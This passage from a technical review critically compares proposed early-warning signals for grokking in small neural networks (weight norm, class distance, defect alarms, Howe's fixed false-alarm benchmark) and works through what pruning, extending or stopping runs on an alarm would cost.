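| 2024 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| 42 | 13,500 | 29,000 |

Three runs can fall in this order by chance. But if the alarm marked a fixed stage on the way to grokking, runs with later alarms should usually grok later.

### Changing the weight decay

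The SCAN and Dyck sweeps vary only learning rate and random seed. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) also varies weight decay, in transformers that learned several operations modulo 97 at once. The table gives averages over three seeds for networks that learned addition and multiplication together.

| Weight decay | Alarm | Grokking | Lead fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6,600 | 13,133 | 53% |
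| 0.5 | 15,400 | 16,200 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 19,133 | 28,200 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 17,667 | 45,067 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 29,467 | 97,933 | 70% |

The alarm came before grokking in all 15 runs, which is the best evidence in these papers that it reliably comes first. But the lead time doesn't follow the power law. Halving the weight decay from 1 to 0.5 delayed grokking by about 3,000 steps, so with the modular-arithmetic exponent of 1.27 the lead time should have grown from about 6,500 steps to 8,500, but it fell to 800.

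The alarm came much earlier for networks that also learned to compute x² + y². With a weight decay of 0.5, the alarm came at step 5,767 on average and the networks grokked at step 25,333. With a weight decay of 0.1, the alarm came at step 5,000 and grokking at step 152,356. The alarms came at similar steps, but the wait between alarm and grokking was more than seven times as long with the lower weight decay.

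Xu reports that the alarm came first in all 27 cases here, with a p-value below one in a hundred million. The cases are three tasks in each of nine networks, and the tasks in a network share one alarm, so there are only nine independent cases. A sign test is also the wrong test for an alarm, because an alarm at step 1 of every run would pass it.

Many of the early alarms at low weight decay seem to come from brief spikes. At a weight decay of 0.3 or less, the defect jumped to between 100 and 5,000 times its baseline and then fell back, while its rolling median stayed flat until just before grokking. One check above the threshold is enough to raise the alarm, so a single spike can trigger it tens of thousands of steps early. Requiring the defect to stay high would stop these spikes from triggering the alarm, but it would probably also remove most of the lead time.

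### Runs that never grok

Xu's SCAN and Dyck sweeps contain only one non-grokking run each. Xu doesn't report whether the alarm fired on either run, so the false-alarm rate on these sweeps is unknown. Even if the alarm had fired on neither, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be 78%.

In a separate set of six control runs without weight decay, three on each task, none grokked. Xu calls this "0 false positives" but doesn't say how many of the six triggered the alarm.

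Xu's modular-arithmetic experiments have far more runs of this kind. Two of the six operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never grokked at any learning rate, so the sweep has 36 non-grokking runs. At a learning rate of 0.001, the defect on these operations rose to between 30 and 50 times its baseline, above the tenfold threshold. The defect must also exceed 20 to raise the alarm, which would require a baseline above about 0.4 for a 50-fold rise or 0.7 for a 30-fold rise. Xu doesn't report the baseline, but concludes from these runs that the alarm condition is "necessary but not sufficient" for grokking, which makes sense only if at least some of them met it.

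If the alarm fired for all six non-grokking runs at that learning rate, its detection rate and false-alarm rate there were both 100%, so it could not help predict whether a run would grok. Over the whole sweep, the alarm fired for at most 60% of the grokking runs. If it fired for more than 60% of the non-grokking runs, then runs with an alarm were less likely to grok than runs without one.

As a separate set of controls, Xu trained the four operations that normally grok with weight decay set to zero, using three seeds each. One of the 12 runs grokked, at step 41,700. Xu writes that the defect accelerated in these runs about as much as in runs with weight decay, which would put the controls far above the tenfold threshold. But a figure caption in the same paper describes the defect in grokking runs as 10 to 1,000 times higher than in the others. These statements could both be true if the baselines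 differed, in which case the absolute floor would decide which controls triggered the alarm.

Xu's networks that learned two operations provide a little more evidence. Without weight decay, their defect at the last checkpoint ranged from 0 to 52. At least one control therefore ended above the floor of 20, and it would have triggered the alarm if its baseline was below about 5. Xu also measured the curvature of the loss surface. The most negative curvature averaged about −50 in the controls, which never grokked, −63 in networks with a weight decay of 1, and −17 in networks with a weight decay of 0.1. By this measure, the controls had a more strongly curved loss surface than some networks that did grok.

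A higher threshold might better separate runs that grok from runs that don't. In the modular-arithmetic experiments at a learning rate of 0.001, the defect reached at least 513 times its baseline in every run that grokked and at most 47 times in runs on the two operations that didn't grok. A threshold of 100 times the baseline would classify all 18 runs correctly. Xu warns that this separation appears only in hindsight, because the defects of the two groups overlap early in training. The defect might pass 100 times its baseline only as the network groks, in which case the alarm would detect grokking without predicting it.

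Reanalyzing Xu's 108 modular-arithmetic runs could settle much of this without new training. For each threshold from 10 to 500 times the baseline, one could count the alarms on the 72 runs that grokked and the 36 that did not, and record how long before grokking the alarms occurred. The 36 non-grokking runs are all on two harder operations, so the test would also need the controls without weight decay and, ideally, some addition runs that fail to grok with the same settings as runs that succeed.

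## Weight norm, class separation and configuration as rival predictors

Wang and colleagues' alarm did worse than a rule that uses only weight decay, and Xu's lead times look much like those of an alarm that always fires at a fixed step. A new alarm is useful only if it predicts grokking better than quantities a researcher knows before training starts or can measure with almost no computation.

### Settings alone

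In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on addition modulo 97, using a learning rate of 0.001 and ten random seeds for each weight decay.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average grokking step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
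| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | none |

In seven of the eight rows, all ten runs had the same outcome. The exception was a weight decay of 2, the only setting where an alarm could help predict whether a run would grok. In the rows where every run grokked, the standard deviation of the grokking step was 10–18% of the average, so a few earlier runs with the same settings could be used to predict the next run's grokking step fairly well.

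The runs that failed to grok at a weight decay of 0.01 may only have been slow. Truong, Truong and colleagues tracked them for 15,000 steps, but cutting weight decay from 1 to 0.1 had already multiplied the grokking time by six. If the cut from 0.1 to 0.01 did the same, grokking would occur near step 76,000.

The learning rate had a larger effect. Cutting it by a factor of 20, from 0.002 to 0.0001, increased the average time to grok by a factor of about 120, from 840 steps to about 100,000. Truong, Truong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that grokking time is inversely proportional to the learning rate, because a straight line fitted to grokking time against the inverse learning rate has an R² of 0.92. But their line predicts that networks with a learning rate of 0.001 will grok about 70 steps before training starts, so a table of past results is a safer guide than the formula.

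Such a table may not carry over to other networks. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) used the same modulus and learning rate with deeper transformers and random batches. At a weight decay of 2, nearly all of its networks grokked, after only 83 epochs, whereas most of Truong, Truong and colleagues' networks did not grok.

Verma also estimated the weight decay at which runs switch from failing to grokking. A logistic curve fitted to 210 runs put it at 0.0158, and above that value the grokking time was roughly

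t ∝ (w − 0.0158)^(−0.757)

where w is the weight decay. The switch came at 0.051 in a feed-forward network and at 0.037 in an LSTM, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time. It was also abrupt. At most 3 of the 10 feed-forward networks grokked at a weight decay of 0.05, but all 10 did at 0.07. The same-settings test proposed earlier needs runs from this narrow range.

Verma tried to predict outcomes there from two measurements of a transformer's *attention heads*, the components that determine which input symbols the model combines. One is the average similarity between the heads' attention patterns, and the other is how much the heads differ in how widely they spread their attention. Computing both adds about 3% to training time.

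A classifier was trained on 998 runs using the attention measurements at epoch 1,000, along with the settings, the weight norm and held-out accuracy. It predicted the long-run outcomes of 50 new runs, at unseen weight decays of 0.025 and 0.04, with an AUROC of 0.80. This was below the 0.85 that Verma had set in advance as the standard for calling the measurements predictors. The classifier relied most on weight decay, followed by the weight norm. Comparing it with a classifier that used only the settings would show whether the attention measurements added anything.

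### The weight norm as a clock

In ordinary training, networks tend to grok when weight decay has shrunk the weight norm to a particular value. Truong, Doan and colleagues found that feed-forward networks learning addition modulo 59 grokked at an average norm between 54.8 and 56.4 for training fractions from 30% to 65%. At a weight decay of 3, the norm at grokking stayed within 1% over a tenfold range of learning rates, even though grokking time changed sevenfold. This norm depends on the weight decay and the modulus, so researchers have to measure it again when either changes.

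If we know the norm at which a network will grok and how fast the norm is falling, we can estimate the grokking time. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* uses the formula

delay = ln(V₁ / V₂) / (2κhw)

where V₁ is the squared weight norm when the network has memorized its training set, V₂ is the squared norm at which it groks, h is the learning rate and w is the weight decay. The constant κ corrects for the optimizer, AdamW, and is about 0.24 for a one-layer transformer. With h = 0.001 and w = 1, a network whose squared norm has to fall to a third of its value will take ln 3 / 0.00048, or about 2,300 steps.

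With constants fitted on one setting, the formula predicted the grokking delay with an average error of 17.7% on 26 runs with other settings, whose delays varied by a factor of 41. Delays differed by about 20% between runs with identical settings, so the formula did about as well as chance variation allows. To improve on it, an early-warning signal would have to predict the differences between runs with the same settings.

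The formula is less reliable when its constants come from other experiments. Truong, Truong and colleagues found that the squared norm declined about three times as fast at the same learning rate and weight decay, perhaps because they fitted the curve differently. Their own method, applied at the moment of memorization, predicts the delay with an average error of 34.6%. In ten of their runs with identical settings, the delay averaged 1,000 steps with a standard deviation of 186, so predicting the average would typically have been off by about 15%. The formula is therefore most useful for settings that nobody has tried.

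The fixed-norm experiments by Truong, Doan and colleagues, mentioned earlier, measured how strongly the norm controls the timing. After each step, they rescaled all the weights to keep the norm at a multiple ρ of the value at which the network normally groks. The grokking time followed

t ∝ e^(αρ)

with α about 7.5. One value of α fitted four different moduli with an R² of 0.996, for ρ between 0.85 and 1.15. Holding the norm 10% higher therefore roughly doubled the wait. With a modulus of 59 and a learning rate of 0.001, the median grokking time was 1,492 steps at ρ = 0.85, 4,077 at 1, and 13,426 at 1.15. At ρ = 1.30 it was 27,925, about 30% less than the law predicts.

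This law describes networks with a fixed weight norm, so it can't directly forecast an ordinary run. A single measurement of the norm is also less informative than one might expect from the law. When Truong, Doan and colleagues rescaled the weights once and continued training, the optimizer restored the norm and the grokking time changed by at most about 15%. The learning rate and weight decay mostly determine how the norm falls, so much of the clock's accuracy comes from those settings.

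Layer normalization breaks the link between total weight norm and grokking. In a one-layer transformer that used it, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across training fractions, whereas the norm of the output layer varied by only 3–5%. Monitoring the output layer's norm would make more sense in such networks.

### The distance between classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes an alarm based on the network's internal representations of held-out examples. On modular arithmetic, each possible answer is a class. Golwala measures the clustering by class described earlier, using the activations just before the output layer:

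ratio = (mean squared distance between class centres) / (mean squared distance of examples from their own class centre)

Suppose each activation is a single number, and one class has examples at 0 and 2 and another at 2 and 4. The class centres are 1 and 3, so the squared distance between them is 4. Every example is 1 away from its centre, so the ratio of the squared distance between centres to the squared distance from an example to its centre is 4. If the centres stay put and the examples move until each is 0.6 from its centre, the ratio rises to 4/0.36, or about 11.

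The alarm fires when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold on one seed and then kept it fixed. In the example above, the threshold would be 10, so the alarm would fire.

Each measurement uses up to 1,500 held-out examples, or about 15 per class for a modulus of 97. Even with no clustering, class centres averaged over 15 random examples would lie slightly apart, giving a ratio of about 0.14. If the network's activations are still nearly random at step 3,000, a small amount of real clustering would trigger the alarm.

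The measurement is slow for such small networks. Golwala reports times of 82 and 136 milliseconds, compared with 3.3 for a training step, so measuring every 100 steps adds 25–41% to the training time. Computing the weight norm takes 0.34 milliseconds.

### Eight seeds and several tasks

Golwala compared the ratio with two other signals on multiplication modulo 97, using eight seeds with the same settings. The first was the weight norm, which triggered an alarm when it fell below 75% of its value at step 3,000. The second was a running average of the gradient over roughly the last 100 steps, which triggered an alarm when it fell below half its value at step 3,000. This average was borrowed from GrokFast, a method that speeds up grokking by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient. Golwala counted a network as having grokked at the first check above 95% held-out accuracy.

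In all eight runs, the class-distance alarm fired before grokking, by 950 ± 250 steps, and the weight-norm alarm fired after it, by 450 ± 200 steps. The smoothed-gradient alarm fired anywhere from 2,300 steps before grokking to 6,500 steps after. In all three runs where it fired before grokking, it did so at step 3,100, the first check after the baseline, so an unusually high baseline may have triggered it.

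The class-distance alarm could also help predict when each run would grok. Always predicting the average grokking step, 5,100, would have left errors with a standard deviation of about 470 steps. Predicting that each run would grok 950 steps after its alarm would have reduced this to 250.

The next table gives the leads on four tasks, with a single run for each. A negative lead means the alarm came after grokking.

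| Task | Grokking step | Class-distance lead | Weight-norm lead | Smoothed-gradient lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 4,400 | 400 (9%) | −700 | −3,000 |
| Multiplication | 3,900 | 400 (10%) | −700 | −3,000 |
| Division | 9,100 | 2,900 (32%) | −700 | −800 |
| Permutation composition | 20,200 | 14,800 (73%) | 12,600 (62%) | 12,500 (62%) |

Golwala concludes that the lead grows with the algebraic difficulty of the task. One run per task is weak evidence for that, because grokking times vary widely. The same multiplication setup with the same seed grokked at step 5,000 in one experiment, 5,900 in another and 6,400 in a third. The lead also tends to be longer in slower runs, whatever the task.

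The 73% lead on permutations is less impressive next to the other signals, which also fired more than 12,000 steps early, at steps 7,600 and 7,700. That was about 2,200 steps after the class-distance alarm. Golwala writes that they responded only around step 12,500, but that figure is their lead time.

The results for different training fractions also depend on the baseline step. The class-distance alarm came 3,400 steps before grokking with a training fraction of 20% and 500 steps before it with 30%, but 500 steps after it with 40% and at the same time with 50%. With this baseline, no alarm could have come before grokking in the last two runs, because the 40% network grokked at step 3,000, when the baseline was only just being set, and the 50% network grokked at the next check. Golwala instead suggests that clustering and generalization happen together when data are plentiful.

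### The fair rival is held-out loss

The ratio uses labelled held-out examples, so to be useful it needs to give an earlier warning than held-out loss and accuracy do, but Golwala compares it only with signals that don't use held-out data.

In an early-stopping experiment on five further multiplication runs, the class-distance alarm came at most 200 steps before an alarm set to fire at 5% held-out accuracy would have. Held-out accuracy 200 steps after the class-distance alarm was 35%, 32%, 37%, 7% and 99%, while guessing would give about 1%. The class-distance alarm's lead averaged 980 steps, so the accuracy curve alone would have given most of it. Held-out loss might have turned earlier still, but Golwala doesn't report it.

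The three values between 32% and 37% might not mark the start of grokking. As with addition, a network that has learned only that the order of the inputs doesn't matter can score about as high as the training fraction, here 30%, so the alarm may have detected that the network learned this symmetry. Division and permutation composition aren't commutative, so comparing the ratio with held-out loss on those tasks would be more informative.

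Golwala also scored no runs that failed to grok. Every run that trained without interference grokked, and the two that failed did so only after Golwala cut their learning rate in response to the alarm. The false-alarm rate is therefore unknown, and these results can't show whether the ratio predicts that a run will grok. Runs near Verma's threshold would test this.

### Why the weight norm looks late, near-perfect and useful

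Golwala's weight-norm alarm was late in every run except the one on permutations. In Wang and colleagues' pool of runs, the norm ranked grokking runs above non-grokking runs almost perfectly. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* used the norm to predict grokking times with an error of under 20%. These results are compatible because each study used the norm differently.

Golwala waited for the weight norm to fall by a fixed 25%, but nothing links that fall to the norm at which networks grok. The alarm's lag behind grokking had a standard deviation of only 200 steps, so a smaller threshold might have given a useful warning. The alarm came at step 5,550 on average, 2,550 steps after the baseline. If the norm was falling at a steady percentage rate, it would have been down 15% by about step 4,440, some 660 steps before the average run grokked. It may instead have fallen mostly around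 the time of grokking, in which case a smaller threshold would help less. Golwala recorded the norm every 100 steps, so testing other thresholds would require no new training.

Wang and colleagues ranked whole runs, which does not require a predictor to give advance warning. Differences in weight decay between those runs probably explain much of the weight norm's success.

The clock uses the most information, namely the norm at memorization, its expected rate of decline and the norm at which similar networks have grokked. It needs constants from an earlier grokking run and assumes that the run being predicted will grok. It also fails when an intervention keeps the norm from following its usual path, as in Howe's tests, where its median lead fell to zero.

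## Lead times at a fixed false-alarm rate and after a change of recipe

Most lead times reported so far lack a usable false-alarm rate and come from runs with much the same training recipe as the runs used to set the threshold. Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* addresses both problems and appears to be the only study to score several predictors of grokking under a common limit on false alarms. Each predictor can raise one alarm per run, and its threshold must keep false alarms within the 5% limit described earlier.

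The study is a single-author preprint from July 2026. Howe recorded predictions, rules and the conditions for abandoning an idea in a public code repository before running the experiments meant to test them. No independent registry holds a copy, so readers have to rely on the repository's dates. The grokking half also reuses runs from Howe's earlier papers, so Howe could have known how those runs ended when designing the predictors. However, Howe tested some of the predictors on new runs and reports failures as well as successes.

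### How Howe altered the runs

The benchmark contains 466 runs, some of small transformers learning modular arithmetic and others of feed-forward networks learning to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. For the digits, Howe used the conditions from *Omnigrok*, in which networks start with unusually large weights. The delay in the ordinary digit runs is therefore probably the time weight decay takes to shrink the weights, so the weight norm should be a good indicator of when these networks will grok.

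Many runs include an *intervention*, a deliberate change to training that speeds up, delays or prevents grokking. Howe's interventions shifted the grokking time by up to a factor of about 100. One rescales the weights after every step to keep their norm fixed. Another sorts the training examples into groups and adds a loss term that is low when the network's internal representations are similar within a group and dissimilar between groups.

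Two companion papers test these interventions on a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. The first six rows of the table come from a grid of 95 runs in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, and the last two come from *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026). Each network had 50,000 epochs to grok.

| Change to training | Runs that grokked |
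|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 |
| GrokFast | 5 of 5 |
| Groups with the same sum, a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Groups with the same difference, a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| No groups, but the weight norm copied from a same-sum run | 0 of 15 |
| Groups of two, (a, b) and (b, a) | 15 of 15 |
| Groups with the same tens in a and in b | 1 of 15 |

The unaltered networks took a median of 19,950 epochs to grok. Combining the same-sum groups with a weight norm held at 45 made grokking a median of 8.6 times faster, and the fastest run took 850 epochs.

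Howe's explanation starts from the rule that Nanda and colleagues found, in which the network represents numbers as positions on circles. The network can use those positions to sort equations by sum or by difference. Sorting by tens takes different features, and the network has to memorize random groups.

These runs are useful for testing an alarm because structure and weight norm are not related to grokking in the usual way. Some networks form part of the right structure and never grok, while others grok at weight norms at which ordinary networks fail.

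### What a 5% limit demands

With Howe's minimum of five non-grokking runs per set, one false alarm is a rate of 20%, so a 5% limit allows none until a set contains 20 such runs. In a smaller set, the threshold must be above the highest signal peak in any non-grokking run. If the peaks in five such runs are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, the threshold has to be above 0.7. If the signal in grokking runs passes 0.7 only as they grok, the predictor gives no lead time, even though a threshold of 0.4 would have given just one false alarm.

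The limit therefore tightly restricts the choice of threshold, but meeting it on only five runs proves little, for the reason given earlier. Howe doesn't give the actual number of non-grokking runs in each part of the grokking benchmark, so we can't say how strong the evidence is.

### Results on handwritten digits

Howe's best forecaster for ordinary digit runs combined several signals, including the weight norm and a measure of what the network had learned. On new random seeds, it raised its alarm a median of 10,400 steps before grokking. Howe reports that this is 60% of the delay between memorization and generalization, which implies a delay of about 17,300 steps. The lead would be a somewhat smaller share of the total time to grokking.

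The forecaster raised no false alarms on structurally blocked runs, which would not grok even with more training. This count seems to leave out budget-censored runs, where Howe considers an alarm legitimate. Howe gives no detection rate for this test. In a further test on fresh runs, some with the norm held at a value not used in earlier runs, the median lead was 18,000 steps, above the pass mark of 5,200 that Howe had set.

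Howe then set the thresholds on ordinary runs only and tested the predictors on altered ones. The weight norm's median lead fell to zero, so it gave no advance warning on at least half of the runs. The combined forecaster also failed, but the measure of learned content, used alone, still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps.

The companion papers show why the norm fails, though on modular addition instead of digits. Howe recorded the weight norm at every epoch of 15 runs with same-sum groups, then trained 15 networks from the same starting weights without the groups, rescaling their weights at each step to follow the recorded norms. None of these networks grokked. One of them was copying the norms of a run that had grokked after 9,800 epochs, so a predictor that uses only the norm could not have told the two apart.

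A clock calibrated on ordinary training also overestimates how much the wait grows with the norm in runs with same-sum groups. Howe held the norm at constant values between 35 and 70, with and without the groups, using three random seeds for each value. Without the groups, the wait grew exponentially with the norm, as in the delay law of Truong, Doan and colleagues. Raising the norm by 10 multiplied the wait by at least 31 without the groups, but by only 1.22 with them.

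This also explains why the combined forecaster failed. A measure of learned content raises false alarms on networks that have formed some structure but won't grok. Checking the norm as well can avoid many of these, because in ordinary training a network with a very high norm won't grok soon. But same-sum groups push the norm to between 105 and 150 in networks that do grok, so a forecaster that has learned to ignore high-norm networks will miss them. The features that prevented false alarms on ordinary runs were the ones the interventions changed. Howe calls this a trade-off between robustness and false alarms.

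Howe reduces this trade-off with another rule, which fires only when the measure of learned content is high and the norm is within a range where grokking is possible. On the altered runs, the rule kept a median lead of 12,400 steps, or 53% of the delay, and missed no grokking runs. Howe took the range from the companion papers rather than fitting it to the benchmark, but those papers study the same interventions, so the range already reflects how altered networks behave. Howe gives no separate false-alarm rate for this rule on the altered runs.

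The benchmark's content measure may also require labels for held-out examples, since the companion papers measure learned structure partly by how closely those examples cluster by their correct answers. If so, the relevant comparison is with held-out loss, as it was for Golwala's ratio. Howe reports no lead time for held-out loss or accuracy on the grokking runs.

Thresholds also failed to transfer between digits and modular arithmetic, whichever task they were fitted to.

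### Why nothing passed on modular arithmetic

On the modular-arithmetic runs, which resemble those in most of the grokking literature, no forecaster met the 5% false-alarm limit. According to Howe, some of the non-grokking networks had formed the complete structure, but something still kept them from generalizing. These networks showed more signs of progress than the grokking networks did before they grokked, so any threshold high enough to exclude them also excluded the early part of the successful runs.

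The 95 runs of the companion paper show how easily this problem can go unnoticed. Howe tracked two measures in each run:

- The *frequency share* is the proportion of the number embedding's strength that lies in its eight strongest frequencies. It rises as the network starts to represent numbers on circles.
- The *class gap* is the average similarity between representations of held-out examples with the same answer, minus the average similarity between those with different answers.

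All 51 networks that grokked had earlier passed either 0.45 on the frequency share or 0.05 on the class gap. None of the other 44 passed 0.8 on the frequency share. The paper concludes that in all 95 runs, structure forms before generalization and predicts it.

But the two halves of this result use different thresholds. One network with same-sum groups ended its 50,000 epochs with a frequency share of 0.54 and a held-out accuracy of 28%, so an alarm at 0.45 would have been false. An alarm at 0.8 would have raised no false alarms, but held-out accuracy jumps as these measures finish rising, so that alarm would probably have detected the jump as it happened instead of predicting it. A forecast needs a single threshold that gives early warning with few false alarms, and the 95 runs don't show that one exists.

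Howe thinks networks like this one are only slow, since their accuracy was still climbing, so an alarm on them might eventually prove correct. This explanation doesn't apply to the blocked networks in the benchmark.

The failure also depends on which networks Howe included. All ten unaltered networks learning addition grokked, so most of the difficult non-grokking runs exist because Howe added a loss term that interferes with grokking. Someone who trains networks in the ordinary way would not encounter those runs. Howe also does not report lead times at looser false-alarm limits, such as 10% or 20%, which might suit a researcher whose runs usually grok.

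The same setup allows an easier test. On modular subtraction, only three of five unaltered networks grokked within 50,000 epochs, although all five had the same settings. A few dozen more such runs would produce grokking and non-grokking networks that differ only in their random seed, without any interventions.

### A lead of 34,200 steps that disappeared

One of Howe's predictors, a *spectral probe* that needed no labelled examples, reached a median lead of 34,200 steps when Howe first validated it. Howe then registered a confirmation test on fresh runs, and the probe failed. It raised false alarms on new structurally blocked runs, and inspecting individual runs showed that it had mostly been detecting the intervention rather than approaching grokking.

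This kind of shortcut can work well on the companion paper's runs. Suppose an alarm's only input is which of the first six recipes in the table a network was trained with. If it fires on unaltered networks, GrokFast, and groups with the same difference, it will detect 29 of the 51 grokking runs and fire on only 1 of the 44 non-grokking runs, a false-alarm rate of 2%, which is well within the limit. It could also fire at step 1, so its lead would be almost the entire run.

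A long lead time is a reason to suspect that a signal is detecting the training recipe rather than the approach of grokking. An added loss term affects training from the start, so a signal that detects the term can fire tens of thousands of steps before grokking. Testing on new random seeds doesn't expose this shortcut if the new runs use the same interventions in the same proportions, because the recipe predicts the outcome equally well in those runs. The remedy is to compare grokking and non-grokking runs within each recipe, or to test on interventions that were not used to fit the predictor.

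### The missing score for loss oscillations

The loss-oscillation method of Notsawo and colleagues lacks a score for lead time at a fixed false-alarm rate. Howe names it as one of the baselines, but neither that paper nor its two companions report a lead time or false-alarm rate for it. Howe refers readers to the repository for the full results. If Howe ran this baseline on the modular-arithmetic runs, it must have failed the 5% limit there, since every forecaster did.

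We would learn little about this signal from its lead time alone, because it uses the first 400 steps and so its alarm comes at step 400 or not at all. On a network that groks after 19,950 steps, even an alarm that fired by chance at step 400 would have a lead of 98% of the grokking time.

The altered runs might also make the oscillations look more predictive than they are, as they did for the spectral probe. Strongly weighted random groups delayed memorization to between 10,000 and 15,000 epochs, so the early loss curves of those networks must look quite different from ordinary ones. None of the networks with random groups grokked, so a high or low spectral energy could seem to predict grokking simply because it identifies those networks. Here too, only a comparison within one recipe would show whether the oscillations predict anything.

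### Forecast and nowcast in language models

Howe had more success with small language models, where earlier research had already identified something to watch. The ability to continue a repeated sequence depends on components called *induction heads*, and the alarm fires when the simpler component described earlier appears. Over the 30 networks with identical settings, the alarm's median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the run, and the rank correlation between when it fired and when the ability appeared was 0.977. A loss threshold, chosen with hindsight to rank the networks as well as possible, ranked them equally well but was a nowcast. Its median lead was 50 steps, and on at least one run it fired 25 steps too late. Howe had planned to compare the signals by correlation alone but now recommends always reporting lead as well.

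Unlike in most grokking studies, settings can't explain any of the differences between these runs. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider's *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* uses the batch size and the amount of text the model reads at once to predict when induction heads form, so its equation gives the same answer for all 30 networks. The networks acquired the ability at steps spanning a range of 1,750, and Howe's forecast narrowed this to an interval 300 steps wide. The interval contained the right step for all 15 networks held back for testing. With the same rule on two new configurations, it was right for 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 networks.

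The rule still failed when the training recipe changed. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between the alarm and the ability about 2.3 times as long, so an interval of fixed length in steps would have missed the ability's appearance. Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction, about 84%, of the step at which the ability appeared, and replaced the fixed gap with a multiplier that predicts the ability at about 1.19 times the alarm step. This worked on all five networks in a test at a new learning rate. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, so the multiplier needs more testing.

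In the language designed to trigger false alarms, the original alarm fired on all 10 blocked networks. Howe's stricter rule fired on none of them, and its median lead was 1,900 steps on the 10 networks that did acquire the ability. Over all 33 blocked networks, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 8.7%, still above Howe's own 5% limit. Only 10 of the 33 came from this harder language, and on those alone the upper bound is 26%.

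## Stopping, extending or altering a run when the alarm sounds

A researcher can respond to an alarm, or to its absence, by dropping the run, stopping it early, giving it more time or changing its settings. False alarms and misses have different consequences in each case.

### Pruning a search over settings

Irina Rish proposes abandoning runs that show no early signal. Suppose, for example, that a researcher plans to train 100 combinations of settings for 10,000 steps each, and 30 of them would grok. By step 400, an alarm has sounded on 80% of the runs that would grok and 50% of the others, and the researcher drops every run without an alarm.

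The alarm has sounded on 24 of the 30 grokking runs and 35 of the other 70, so 59 runs continue. The first 400 steps of all 100 runs take 40,000 steps, and the remaining 9,600 steps of the 59 runs take 566,400. The total is 606,400 steps, 39% fewer than the 1,000,000 needed to finish every run, but 6 of the 30 grokking runs are lost. Stopping 41 runs at random would save as many steps but lose about 12 grokking runs.

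Wang and colleagues measured these rates on their test runs, 29% of which grokked. But their alarm needs two windows of 500 steps, so it can't sound by step 400, and nobody has measured either rate for a decision that early. With the same rates, deciding at step 5,000 would save only 205,000 steps and still lose 6 settings.

The next table keeps the decision at step 400 and changes the number of settings that grok.

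| Settings that grok | Total steps | Grokking settings lost | Steps saved per lost setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 534,400 | 1 | 465,600 |
| 30 of 100 | 606,400 | 6 | 65,600 |
| 50 of 100 | 664,000 | 10 | 33,600 |
| 80 of 100 | 750,400 | 16 | 15,600 |

Pruning pays if losing a grokking setting costs the researcher less than the number of steps in the last column. With detection rate d, false-alarm rate f and base rate q, that number is

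9,600 × (1 + (1 − q)(1 − f) / (q(1 − d))).

If any grokking setting will do, the researcher can replace one lost to pruning by searching further. In the original example, finding each grokking setting takes about 25,300 steps with pruning and 33,300 without, a 24% reduction. If 80% of settings grok, the reduction is only 6%.

A researcher mapping which settings grok can't replace a lost setting with another, because the map would still be wrong at that setting. Slow runs near the boundary may also show the weakest early signal. If so, the errors would cluster there and make the grokking region look too small. One safeguard is to finish a random sample of the dropped runs. Finishing 10 of the 41 would cut the saving from 39% to 30%, and there would still be about a one in six chance that none of the 10 grokked, leaving the problem unnoticed.

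Some of this pruning can be done without an alarm. Weight decay alone was enough to classify all of Wang and colleagues' test runs correctly, so a researcher could have skipped the runs that would not grok instead of training each one for 400 steps.

### Giving a run more time

An alarm might also help a researcher decide which failed runs to extend. In the example, 70 runs reach step 10,000 without grokking, and the alarm sounded in 35 of them. Extending only those 35 by another 10,000 steps takes 350,000 steps, compared with 700,000 for extending all 70.

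But if the alarm sounds equally often on slow runs and on runs that will never grok, this finds half of the slow runs for half the compute, which is no better than picking 35 failures at random. We can't tell from Wang and colleagues' test whether their alarm does better, because they didn't extend the failed runs.

The researcher also needs to know how long to wait. Howe's rule for small language models limits the wait by predicting that the ability will appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. If the alarm sounds at step 5,000 and the ability hasn't appeared by step 6,800, the forecast has failed and the researcher can reconsider the run. But the rule applies to repeated sequences, not to grokked arithmetic. Xu's alarm gives no comparable limit, since the wait after it differed nearly sixfold between two SCAN runs with the same settings.

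### Stopping at the alarm

Golwala proposes using the class-distance alarm to stop training early. For the five multiplication runs mentioned earlier, with a stopping point 200 steps after the alarm, Golwala reports an average saving of 18.6%. That figure counts all the steps between the alarm and grokking, including the 200 for which training would have continued. Excluding those 200 steps, the average saving is 14.4%.

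| Seed | Alarm | Stopping point | Grokking step | Steps saved after stopping | Held-out accuracy at the stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,800 | 12.5% | 35.2% |
| 1 | 4,000 | 4,200 | 5,200 | 19.2% | 31.6% |
| 2 | 4,400 | 4,600 | 5,100 | 9.8% | 36.5% |
| 42 | 3,900 | 4,100 | 5,900 | 30.5% | 7.1% |
| 123 | 3,500 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 0% | 99.3% |

Four of the five networks had not generalized when training would have stopped. The fifth had, but training would have stopped at the step where it grokked, so stopping early would have saved nothing. Early stopping would have saved the most training on the worst network.

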